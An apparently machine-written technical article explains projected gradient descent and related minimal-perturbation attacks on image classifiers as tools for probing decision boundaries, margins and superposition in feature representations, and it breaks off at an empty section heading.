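# Projected gradient descent attacks as probes of decision boundaries in learned feature representations

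## Classifiers, feature representations and projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an input that will make a neural network misclassify it. For example, an image classifier may correctly label a photograph as a cat. PGD shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the classifier's error fastest, then recomputes the directions and repeats, keeping the total change below a fixed size. The altered photograph usually looks the same to a person, but the classifier often gives it another label. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they mostly use PGD to test how well a classifier resists them.

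The same run of the algorithm also provides information about the classifier. Each step depends on how the network's scores respond to small changes in the current input, and the network's internal activations change as the input changes. Some researchers therefore record these changes and use the attack to study where a network's decision boundaries lie and how it represents inputs on either side of them.

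### Features, logits and boundaries

A typical neural network classifier has two parts. The first is a stack of layers that turns the input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) into a vector of activations $h(x)$, called the feature representation. The second is a single linear layer, which computes a score, or logit, for each class $c$:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is a vector of learned weights and $b_c$ is a learned constant. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$, without changing their order.

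*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes $w_c$ as the direction along which the network measures evidence for class $c$. The feature vector often has relatively few entries. ResNet-18, a common image network, reduces a photograph of about 150,000 numbers to 512 features. For the ImageNet photograph collection, it computes 1,000 logits from these features, one per class. A thousand class vectors in 512 dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so evidence for one class also counts for or against some others.

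*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where $z_i = z_j$. Crossing this boundary changes the prediction only if no third class scores higher. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the boundary as the set of points for which every neighbourhood contains two inputs with different predicted labels.

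In the last feature layer the boundary is flat. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

$$z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h + (b_i - b_j) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a hyperplane, the generalisation of a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The vector $w_i - w_j$ is perpendicular to it and is called the boundary normal. Anyone with access to the weights can read this boundary off exactly, without running an attack at all.

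In input space the same boundary is generally curved, because $h(x)$ is a nonlinear function of $x$. If the network's units are piecewise linear, the boundary consists of flat facets and bends where they meet. For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs and its features are their squares, $h = (x_1^2, x_2^2)$. Class A has the logit $h_1 + h_2$, and class B has the constant logit 1. The boundary is then the straight line $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ in feature space and a circle of radius 1 in input space.

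A point's margin is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, and it depends on the space in which that distance is measured. In the toy network, the input $(0.5, 0)$ is 0.5 away from the circle, and the nearest boundary point is $(1, 0)$. The input's features are $(0.25, 0)$, which are about 0.53 away from the line, and the nearest point on the line is $(0.625, 0.375)$. That point corresponds to an input near $(0.79, 0.61)$, which is in quite a different direction from the original input than $(1, 0)$ is. So the shortest path across the boundary in one space may not be the shortest in the other.

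For an input of predicted class $i$, the feature-space distance to the hyperplane shared with class $j$ is $(z_i - z_j)/\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$. Deep networks have no comparable formula for the input-space margin, but attacks can bound it from above. If an attack finds a misclassified input at distance $d$ from a correctly classified one, the straight line between them must cross the boundary, so the margin is at most $d$. Burfitt and colleagues use attacks to get this upper bound.

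### How the attack developed

Adversarial examples in deep networks go back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that made the network assign $x + r$ a chosen wrong label, and approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser. Changes too small to notice made AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, chosen by the optimiser, reduced its accuracy to zero.

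Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that nearly linear behaviour is enough to explain this. Suppose a score is $w \cdot x$, with $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. No pixel has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of pixels. The argument suggests a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

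$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $y$ the true label. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST pixels, which run from 0 to 1, this gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Taking one large step assumes that the gradient at the starting point stays accurate for the whole step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead took many small steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the pixels back into range each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation, and ran it from random starting points. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out that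 the name is slightly misleading, because the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss.

### The algorithm

PGD needs a loss $L$, a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (the largest allowed change, in some norm), a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps. We write $\delta^t$ for the perturbation after $t$ steps. The attack runs as follows.

1. Draw $\delta^0$ at random from the allowed region, or set it to zero.
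2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g^t = \nabla_x L(x + \delta^t, y)$. The network's weights stay fixed. (Training does the reverse, and adjusts the weights while the inputs stay fixed.)
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back to the nearest allowed perturbation. For images, also clip the pixels to their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Optionally restart from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

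Steps 3 and 4 depend on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed region is a box, and projection means clipping each coordinate to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\pm\varepsilon}\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\big)$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so the allowed region is a ball, and projection shrinks any vector that is too long:

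$$u = \delta^t + \alpha\,\frac{g^t}{\lVert g^t\rVert_2}, \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert u\rVert_2}\Big)\,u$$

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, derive both updates by choosing, among all steps of length at most $\alpha$ in the chosen norm, the one that raises the loss most according to the current gradient. Both updates rescale the gradient because, as they note, the raw gradient is typically too small near the original example to make useful progress.

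The choice of norm affects how the path should be interpreted. An $\ell_2$ step points along the gradient. An $\ell_\infty$ step discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as the pixel that affects it most. Budgets also can't be compared directly across norms. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, Maini and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.03$ in $\ell_\infty$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in $\ell_2$. A perturbation at a corner of that $\ell_\infty$ box has a Euclidean length of about 1.66, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

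The choice of loss decides where the attack goes. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and usually maximises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $k$ and lowers the loss for that class, which in the $\ell_\infty$ version just reverses the sign:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\pm\varepsilon}\big(\delta^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \delta^t, k))\big)$$

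Kurakin and colleagues used the targeted form of the attack because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compare the gradients of several losses. For untargeted cross-entropy the gradient is

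$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i - (1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y,$$

so the attack lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others at once, each in proportion to its current probability. A common alternative, the margin loss $z_m - z_y$, where $m$ is the highest-scoring wrong class, has the gradient $\nabla_x z_m - \nabla_x z_y$. It involves one pair of classes at a time, though $m$ can change along the way. A path under cross-entropy may therefore reflect several boundaries together, and a path under the margin loss reflects whichever one is currently in front.

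Random restarts matter more when PGD is used to probe a decision boundary than when it is used to test robustness. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A single run therefore gives a fair idea of how high the loss can go near an input, but it finds only one of many nearly perpendicular directions that raise the loss about equally.

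The number of steps also matters. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that an undefended ImageNet network misclassified images after a median of three steps, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. Most of a typical twenty-step path on such a network therefore lies beyond the boundary. When the attack fails, it often cycles, stepping out of the box and getting projected back onto the same few points. The last steps of a long path may then reflect the shape of the box more than the network.

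### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

The standard summary of an attack is robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues define it as the percentage of test images that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general, so in practice researchers report accuracy under a particular attack. That figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. One of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks scored 93.2% against 40 steps from a single start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The network and the budget were the same both times. (PGD can also fail because the gradients carry no useful information, and then the bound may be very loose.)

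Adversarial training means training a network on inputs that an attack has perturbed, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on original images and the loss on images perturbed by their one-step method. The error rate of one type of MNIST network on such perturbed images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a min-max problem,

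$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training example, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss at the point PGD found. In 2017 their best CIFAR-10 network trained this way got 87.3% of unperturbed images right and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unperturbed images with ordinary training, so the resistance had a cost in accuracy. A network with ordinary training only is a standard model, and one with adversarial training is a robust model, though "robust" here always means relative to some attack and budget.

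### From attack to probe

A robustness test records only whether the attack changed each input's label. A probe also records everything else the attack computed, including the direction and length of the perturbation, the intermediate points, and the features at each of them. The sequence of points is called the attack path. The feature displacement, $\Delta h = h(x + \delta) - h(x)$, is the difference between the final and original features. Stevinson and colleagues take its dot product with each class vector $w_c$ to measure how far the attack moved the features towards or away from each class.

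Measuring robust accuracy and recording attack paths call for different procedures. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) did both with small networks trained on pictures of clothing. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD with three random restarts and kept the worst result for each image. To record paths, Durgule used a single random start, so that each image had one path rather than one selected from several. The recordings covered only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, 3,000 per model, because an image that starts on the wrong side of the boundary has no crossing to record.

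Other researchers have changed the search. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) runs PGD inside restricted parts of the allowed region to estimate how sparse the successful perturbations are. Paiton and colleagues drop the fixed limit on perturbation size and look for the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary. They then look for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on, to map the boundary in many directions around one image.

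Researchers have also used gradient-based perturbation with three objectives, and what the results mean depends on the objective. The usual objective is to raise a classification loss by changing the input, as in the formulas above. This changes the features only as a side effect, and the labels determine how they change.

The attack can also target the features directly. The attacker picks a feature vector $h^*$, often that of another image, and changes the input to minimise $\lVert h(x+\delta) - h^*\rVert$ within the budget. This objective doesn't use class labels, so the result shows which feature vectors a small input change can reach, regardless of the class the network assigns to them.

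Finally, one can perturb the hidden activations instead of the input, then run the remaining layers as usual. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 to generate extra training data, and their early impression was that perturbing the higher layers helped more than perturbing the input. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with networks whose activations have no upper limit. During training, those activations grew until the perturbation was small by comparison, so a perturbation budget in a hidden layer has no fixed meaning unless one also reports the scale of the activations. A more basic difficulty is that direct perturbation shows how the later layers respond to a feature vector, but not whether any input could produce it. In the toy network above, both features are squares, so no input can produce the features $(-1, 3)$, but one can still set the activations to those values and read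 off a label.

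## What theory predicts about the direction of an attack

When a network's last layer is linear, the direction of a PGD step has an exact formula in terms of the class weight vectors, the current class probabilities and how strongly each feature responds to each part of the input. Researchers can therefore predict an attack path from the decision boundaries and see how much of the actual path comes from something else.

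### A mixture of boundary normals

Take the features $h$ and logits $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ defined earlier, and an input with true class $y$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Raising $z_k$ by a small amount raises the logarithm by $p_k$ times that amount. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is therefore

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y),$$

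where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Each difference $w_k - w_y$ is the normal of the boundary between $y$ and $k$, pointing towards $k$. So the gradient is a mixture of boundary normals, and each wrong class counts in proportion to its current probability. Call this mixture $m$.

PGD changes the input, though, and can't move the features directly. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the features, the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes with input component $j$. By the chain rule,

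$$\nabla_x L = J^\top m.$$

With only two classes, $m$ is a multiple of a single normal. The probability changes only the length of $m$, and PGD rescales the gradient, so the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss produce the same path. With ten classes, the mixture may point between boundaries. If all nine wrong classes are equally likely, $m$ points from $w_y$ towards the average of the other class vectors, which generally isn't perpendicular to any one boundary.

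A targeted attack uses different weights. To raise the probability of class $t$, it moves the features along $\sum_k p_k (w_t - w_k)$. If the network confidently predicts class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and this sum is almost exactly $w_t - w_y$. The attack therefore starts along the normal to the boundary between $y$ and $t$, so it is the more natural choice for studying a particular pair of classes.

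Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can also change the mixture, even though it leaves every predicted label, and so every boundary, unchanged. For example, if two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 2, their weights in the mixture have a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the ratio to about 22,000 to 1, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to about 1.1 to 1. Two networks with identical boundaries can therefore give different attack paths.

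In extreme cases the gradient vanishes, because the weights in $m$ sum to $1 - p_y$, which a computer rounds to zero when the logits are large enough. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss against a CIFAR-10 network with this problem and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2% at a budget of 8/255. They then divided the logits by a million, which does not move the decision boundaries, and the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size.

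### From a step in the input to a step in the features

An $\ell_2$ step of size $\alpha$ changes the input by $\alpha J^\top m / \lVert J^\top m \rVert_2$. For a small step, multiplying by $J$ gives the resulting feature displacement:

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\,\frac{J J^\top m}{\lVert J^\top m \rVert_2}.$$

The displacement is parallel to $m$ only if $m$ is an eigenvector of $JJ^\top$, meaning a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. This is guaranteed if changes to the input can move the features equally easily in all directions. If $m$ is not an eigenvector, the displacement tilts towards the directions in which the features are most sensitive. For an $\ell_\infty$ step, $\Delta h \approx \alpha J\,\mathrm{sign}(J^\top m)$. In both cases, the angle between $\Delta h$ and $m$ stays below 90 degrees as long as the gradient isn't zero, because a small step always raises the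 loss.

In a small example, a network has two inputs, two features and two classes. Its Jacobian is $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ everywhere, so the first feature is four times as sensitive as the second. The boundary normal is $n = (1, 1)$, and the true class's logit is 1 higher than the other's. To reach the boundary, the attack must move the features by a $\Delta h$ that satisfies $n \cdot \Delta h = 1$.

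The gradient is $J^\top n = (2, 0.5)$. An $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient and moves the features along $JJ^\top n = (4, 0.25)$, about 41 degrees away from the normal. An $\ell_\infty$ step changes both inputs equally and moves the features along $(2, 0.5)$, about 31 degrees away from the normal. Moving the features exactly along the normal would require a much larger change to the second input.

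| Route to the boundary | Input change | Feature displacement | Angle to normal | $\ell_2$ size of input change | $\ell_\infty$ size of input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ step | (0.471, 0.118) | (0.941, 0.059) | 41° | 0.485 | 0.471 |
| $\ell_\infty$ step | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | 31° | 0.566 | 0.4 |
| Along the normal | (0.25, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0° | 1.031 | 1 |

Moving along the normal is the shortest route in feature space, but it requires more than twice the $\ell_2$ budget, so the $\ell_2$ attack takes a longer route through feature space that changes the input less.

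So a large angle between a recorded displacement and the boundary normal doesn't show that the attack ignored the boundary. With this Jacobian, the angle for an $\ell_2$ step could be as large as 62 degrees if the normal pointed mostly along the insensitive feature. If one feature direction were a hundred times as sensitive as another, it could be almost 89 degrees. The appropriate comparison is with $JJ^\top m$, which one can compute at every step. (For networks whose features are a linear function of the input, Stevinson and colleagues prove that $J^\top n$ is the best possible $\ell_2$ perturbation for a given pair of classes.)

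An attack cannot easily avoid the Jacobian by finding the nearest boundary point in feature space and working out which input produces it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack* that common network operations discard information. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs zero for every negative number. Several inputs can therefore share one feature vector, and there is no general formula for recovering an input from its features. Yang and colleagues instead minimise the feature-space distance to the boundary by gradient descent on the input, and that gradient again depends on the Jacobian.

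### How a path turns from one class to another

The mixture $m$ changes during an attack because the probabilities change, and the Jacobian usually changes too. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant within each region where the same units are active, and jumps when the input enters another region. The attack's path can therefore bend even though the boundaries in the last feature layer are flat.

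Adding a third class while keeping $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ shows the effect of the probabilities alone. The boundary with class A has normal $(0, 1)$ and a logit gap of 1, and the boundary with class B has normal $(1, 0)$ and a logit gap of 1.5. In feature space, A's boundary is nearer, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.5 for B's. In input space, B's boundary is nearer, at a distance of 0.75 compared with 2 for A's, because class B depends on the sensitive feature.

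At the start, A is 1.65 times as probable as B, so the mixture is weighted towards A and is 59 degrees from B's normal. But the Jacobian weights the first feature so heavily that the first small $\ell_2$ step moves the features within 6 degrees of B's normal. B becomes the most likely wrong class once the input has moved about 0.29, and the path crosses B's boundary at a distance of about 0.77. By then, the mixture is only 22 degrees from B's normal.

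With the margin loss, however, an attack with a budget of 1 fails if it starts at the original input, although there are misclassified inputs just over 0.75 away. Class A has the highest wrong logit at the start, so the gradient involves only the second input, and following it never raises B's logit. A random start inside the $\ell_2$ ball would put B ahead of A about a third of the time, and then the attack would succeed.

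Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) analyse this kind of failure in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Their simplest case has a single input and three classes. One wrong class's score gets closer to the true class's score towards the right edge of the allowed interval but stays below it, while the other wrong class's score exceeds it near the left edge. An attack that starts in the right half moves to the right edge and stops there, where the input is still correctly classified. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

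For a linear classifier, both the margin loss and the cross-entropy loss are convex functions of the input, so gradient ascent can lead to any of several local peaks on the edge of the allowed region, depending on where it starts. Gowal and colleagues drew a million random three-class linear classifiers and ran PGD with two starts on each. PGD found a successful perturbation in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one of the wrong classes was reachable.

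They target each wrong class separately, so each run maximises a single logit difference. If the network is linear throughout a convex allowed region, this difference is also linear and has no inferior local maxima, and they prove that the method always finds the best perturbation. Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, separate targeting gave a robust accuracy of 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD using the same number of gradient evaluations. On their MNIST network, which behaves less linearly near the data, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, giving 88.21% compared with 88.43% for separate targeting.

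In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-scoring wrong class changed during attacks with the margin loss on robust CIFAR-10 models. With Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size, it changed at least once for only 1.36% of inputs. With their own attack, which adds a multiple of the previous search direction to each new gradient, it changed at least once for 42.47%. Their attack succeeded where Auto-PGD had failed on 0.68% of all images, and in 96.14% of these cases it was attacking a different class at the end.

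In theory, PGD with the margin loss can turn toward a different wrong class partway through an attack, but it seems to almost always stay with the one that was ahead at the beginning. A recorded path that never turns is therefore weak evidence that no other boundary is close by. The results might differ for the cross-entropy loss, which gives every wrong class some weight from the start.

### Why PGD does not find the nearest boundary point

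PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, so nothing makes the attack stop at the boundary or return to it. In the two-class example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the path crosses the boundary at 0.485 and continues to the edge of the ball, where the wrong class leads by 1.06.

Stopping at the first crossing would help, but the attack may have been heading for a boundary that isn't the nearest. Suppose class A's boundary is 0.5 away from an input, and A's score gains 1 on the true class's score for each unit of distance towards that boundary. Class B's boundary is 0.6 away, but B's score gains 2 per unit. With a budget of 1, an attack can give A a lead of at most 0.5 by moving straight towards A's boundary, or give B a lead of at most 0.8 by moving straight towards B's. If those two directions are at right angles, the highest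 margin loss lies beyond B's boundary, even though A's is closer. With a budget of 0.55, the attack can reach only A's boundary, so the best direction depends on the budget.

This is why Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, rejected norm-constrained attacks such as PGD for measuring margins. One could rerun PGD with many budgets and note the smallest that works, but this is slow. Croce and Hein needed about 31,900 seconds to run PGD with 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five budgets. A single run of their own attack, also with 100 restarts, covered all five budgets in about 12,100 seconds.

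### Attacks that minimise distance

Minimal-perturbation attacks make the distance the objective and misclassification the constraint:

$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta).$$

Solving this exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, as Croce and Hein note, so in practice the attacks approximate it. Most start from what the answer would be if the network were linear. A perturbation of $\ell_p$ size $d$ can change a linear function with gradient $v$ by at most $d\lVert v \rVert_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Dividing the logit gap by the largest possible change per unit of distance gives the linearised distance:

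$$d_p \approx \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert J^\top (w_k - w_y) \rVert_q}.$$

For $\ell_2$ perturbations, $q$ is 2. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $q$ is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the two-class example, the formula gives $1/2.06 = 0.485$ for $\ell_2$ and $1/2.5 = 0.4$ for $\ell_\infty$, as in the table. It differs from the feature-space distance, $(z_y - z_k)/\lVert w_k - w_y \rVert$, only in the Jacobian and the choice of norm. In the three-class example, the formula correctly gives B as the nearest class, whereas the margin loss started with A.

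In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) turned the formula into an algorithm. It computes the linearised distance to every class, moves to the nearest of the estimated boundaries, and repeats both steps from there until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it is past the boundary. The method is greedy and, as they say, is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

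The network with squared features from the previous section shows how the linearised distance can be wrong. Its boundary is the circle of radius 1, and the input $(0.5, 0)$ is 0.5 away from it. The logit gap at that input is 0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the linearised distance is 0.75, which is 50% more than the true distance. DeepFool jumps to $(1.25, 0)$ and stops there because the label has changed. At the centre of the circle the gradient is zero, so the formula gives no finite distance, although the true distance is 1.

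Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combined the distance and the constraint in one objective. For a target class $t$, their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

The second term is positive until $t$ has the highest logit and zero afterwards, leaving only the distance to minimize. If $c$ is too small, the attack stays near the original input and never crosses the boundary, and if $c$ is too large, it crosses quickly wherever the logits change fastest. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find a small $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. They build the objective from logits because a loss based on probabilities is nearly flat around a confidently classified input. For one such loss, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original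 image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so no single $c$ worked well throughout the search.

Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier adversarial attack*, approach the boundary from the other side. Their attack first adds random noise to the image until the network misclassifies it. It then minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 - \lambda \log\Big(\max_{i \neq y} z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\Big).$$

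The logarithm's penalty grows without limit as the input approaches the boundary, which keeps the input on the misclassified side. Gradually reducing $\lambda$ lets the input settle closer to the boundary. If a step crosses back over the boundary, the attack backtracks along that step until the input is misclassified again.

After its first step, DeepFool moves from the current point without accounting for how far that point is from the original image. Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack addresses this by projecting both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moving to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever the attack crosses the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there.

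Where the boundary is smooth, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. We can therefore check the result of any of these $\ell_2$ attacks by testing whether $\delta$ is parallel to $J^\top(w_k - w_y)$, computed at the crossing point. If it isn't, moving along the boundary in some direction leads to a point closer to the original input. Passing the check doesn't prove that the crossing point is the nearest one, since other parts of the boundary may be closer.

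### Locating a crossing and bounding the margin

Any successful attack, including PGD, can be used to locate a boundary point precisely. The straight line from the original input $x$ to the misclassified input $x + \delta$ must cross the boundary, and a binary search finds a crossing:

1. Classify the midpoint of the current segment.
2. If the label is still correct, keep the far half. Otherwise keep the near half.
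3. Repeat until the segment is short enough.

Ten rounds shrink the segment to about a thousandth of its original length. Each needs one forward pass through the network and no gradients.

Croce and Hein use a faster variant that also uses the size of the logit gap. If the true class leads by $a$ at one end of the segment and trails by $b$ at the other, they try the point a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the way along. On the circle, the search starts with the segment from $(0.5, 0)$ to DeepFool's end point $(1.25, 0)$. The first three guesses for the first coordinate are 0.929, 0.992 and 0.999, so the estimated distance falls from 0.75 to almost exactly 0.5. The method works best when logits change nearly linearly along the segment. Carlini and Wagner found this pattern for the target logit on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where its correlation with position along the line was above 0.9.

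The search finds one crossing on the line, but not necessarily the first, because the label may change more than once. The distance to the crossing it finds is still an upper bound on the margin, and a tighter one than the length of $\delta$. After many attacks on the same input, the shortest distance found is the best available bound.

A failed attack gives no lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and attacks can differ greatly in how often they succeed. On one CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and colleagues found that, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 120/255, PGD caused 59.8% of the images to be misclassified and the log-barrier attack 99.9%. However, minimal-perturbation attacks are not always stronger than PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD gave slightly lower average robust accuracy than Croce and Hein's attack for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

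Restricting the search can loosen the bound much further. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on 100-dimensional synthetic data in which only one direction carried information about the label. Using DeepFool, they measured a median distance to the boundary of 2.5 along that direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. Both are valid upper bounds on the distance in the full space, but the larger one is too loose to help much in estimating it.

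A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation works. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, use a condition that gives both lower and upper bounds. Let $f$ be the true class's lead in a two-class problem, and suppose its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then after moving a distance $r$, the linear prediction of $f$ is wrong by at most $Lr^2/2$. In the two-class example, the lead was 1 and the gradient had length 2.06. If the network were instead nonlinear with $L = 1$, the margin would lie between 0.438 and 0.562. The lower figure is the shortest distance at which $f$ could reach zero, and the upper figure is the distance by which it must have reached zero along the steepest route. The linearised estimate of 0.485 lies inside this range but is not a bound.

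For ReLU networks the gradient jumps from one linear region to the next, so generally no finite $L$ exists. Exact methods exist for these networks, but Croce and Hein point out that they don't scale to the large networks in common use. Finlay and colleagues note that provable lower bounds are often far below the smallest perturbation that any attack has found.

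## Experiments on networks whose geometry is controlled

In a network trained on photographs, nobody knows the correct label of every possible input, or exactly which direction represents which property of an image. Some researchers have therefore tested attacks on networks whose geometry they can set or change. Most of these experiments concern superposition, which forces some feature directions to overlap.

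### Superposition and interference

Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. "Feature" here means a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, which the layer represents as a direction in its activation space. The activation vector is a sum of these directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature in the current input. If the directions have length 1, a later layer can estimate feature $j$ by taking a dot product:

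$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is called interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ such directions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn representations in which features interfere with each other if those features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Few features were then active at once, so they interfered little on a typical input, and a ReLU at the output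 removed much of the remaining interference.

The features also have to be recoverable, which depends on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two sparse features that share one dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

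An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data almost never contains. Suppose the inputs are the features themselves, each can change by at most 0.02, and 50 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1. Raising feature $j$ alone by 0.02 increases its readout by 0.02. Raising the other 50 by the same amount adds 0.1, so most of the change comes from features other than $j$.

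### A task with a known correct answer

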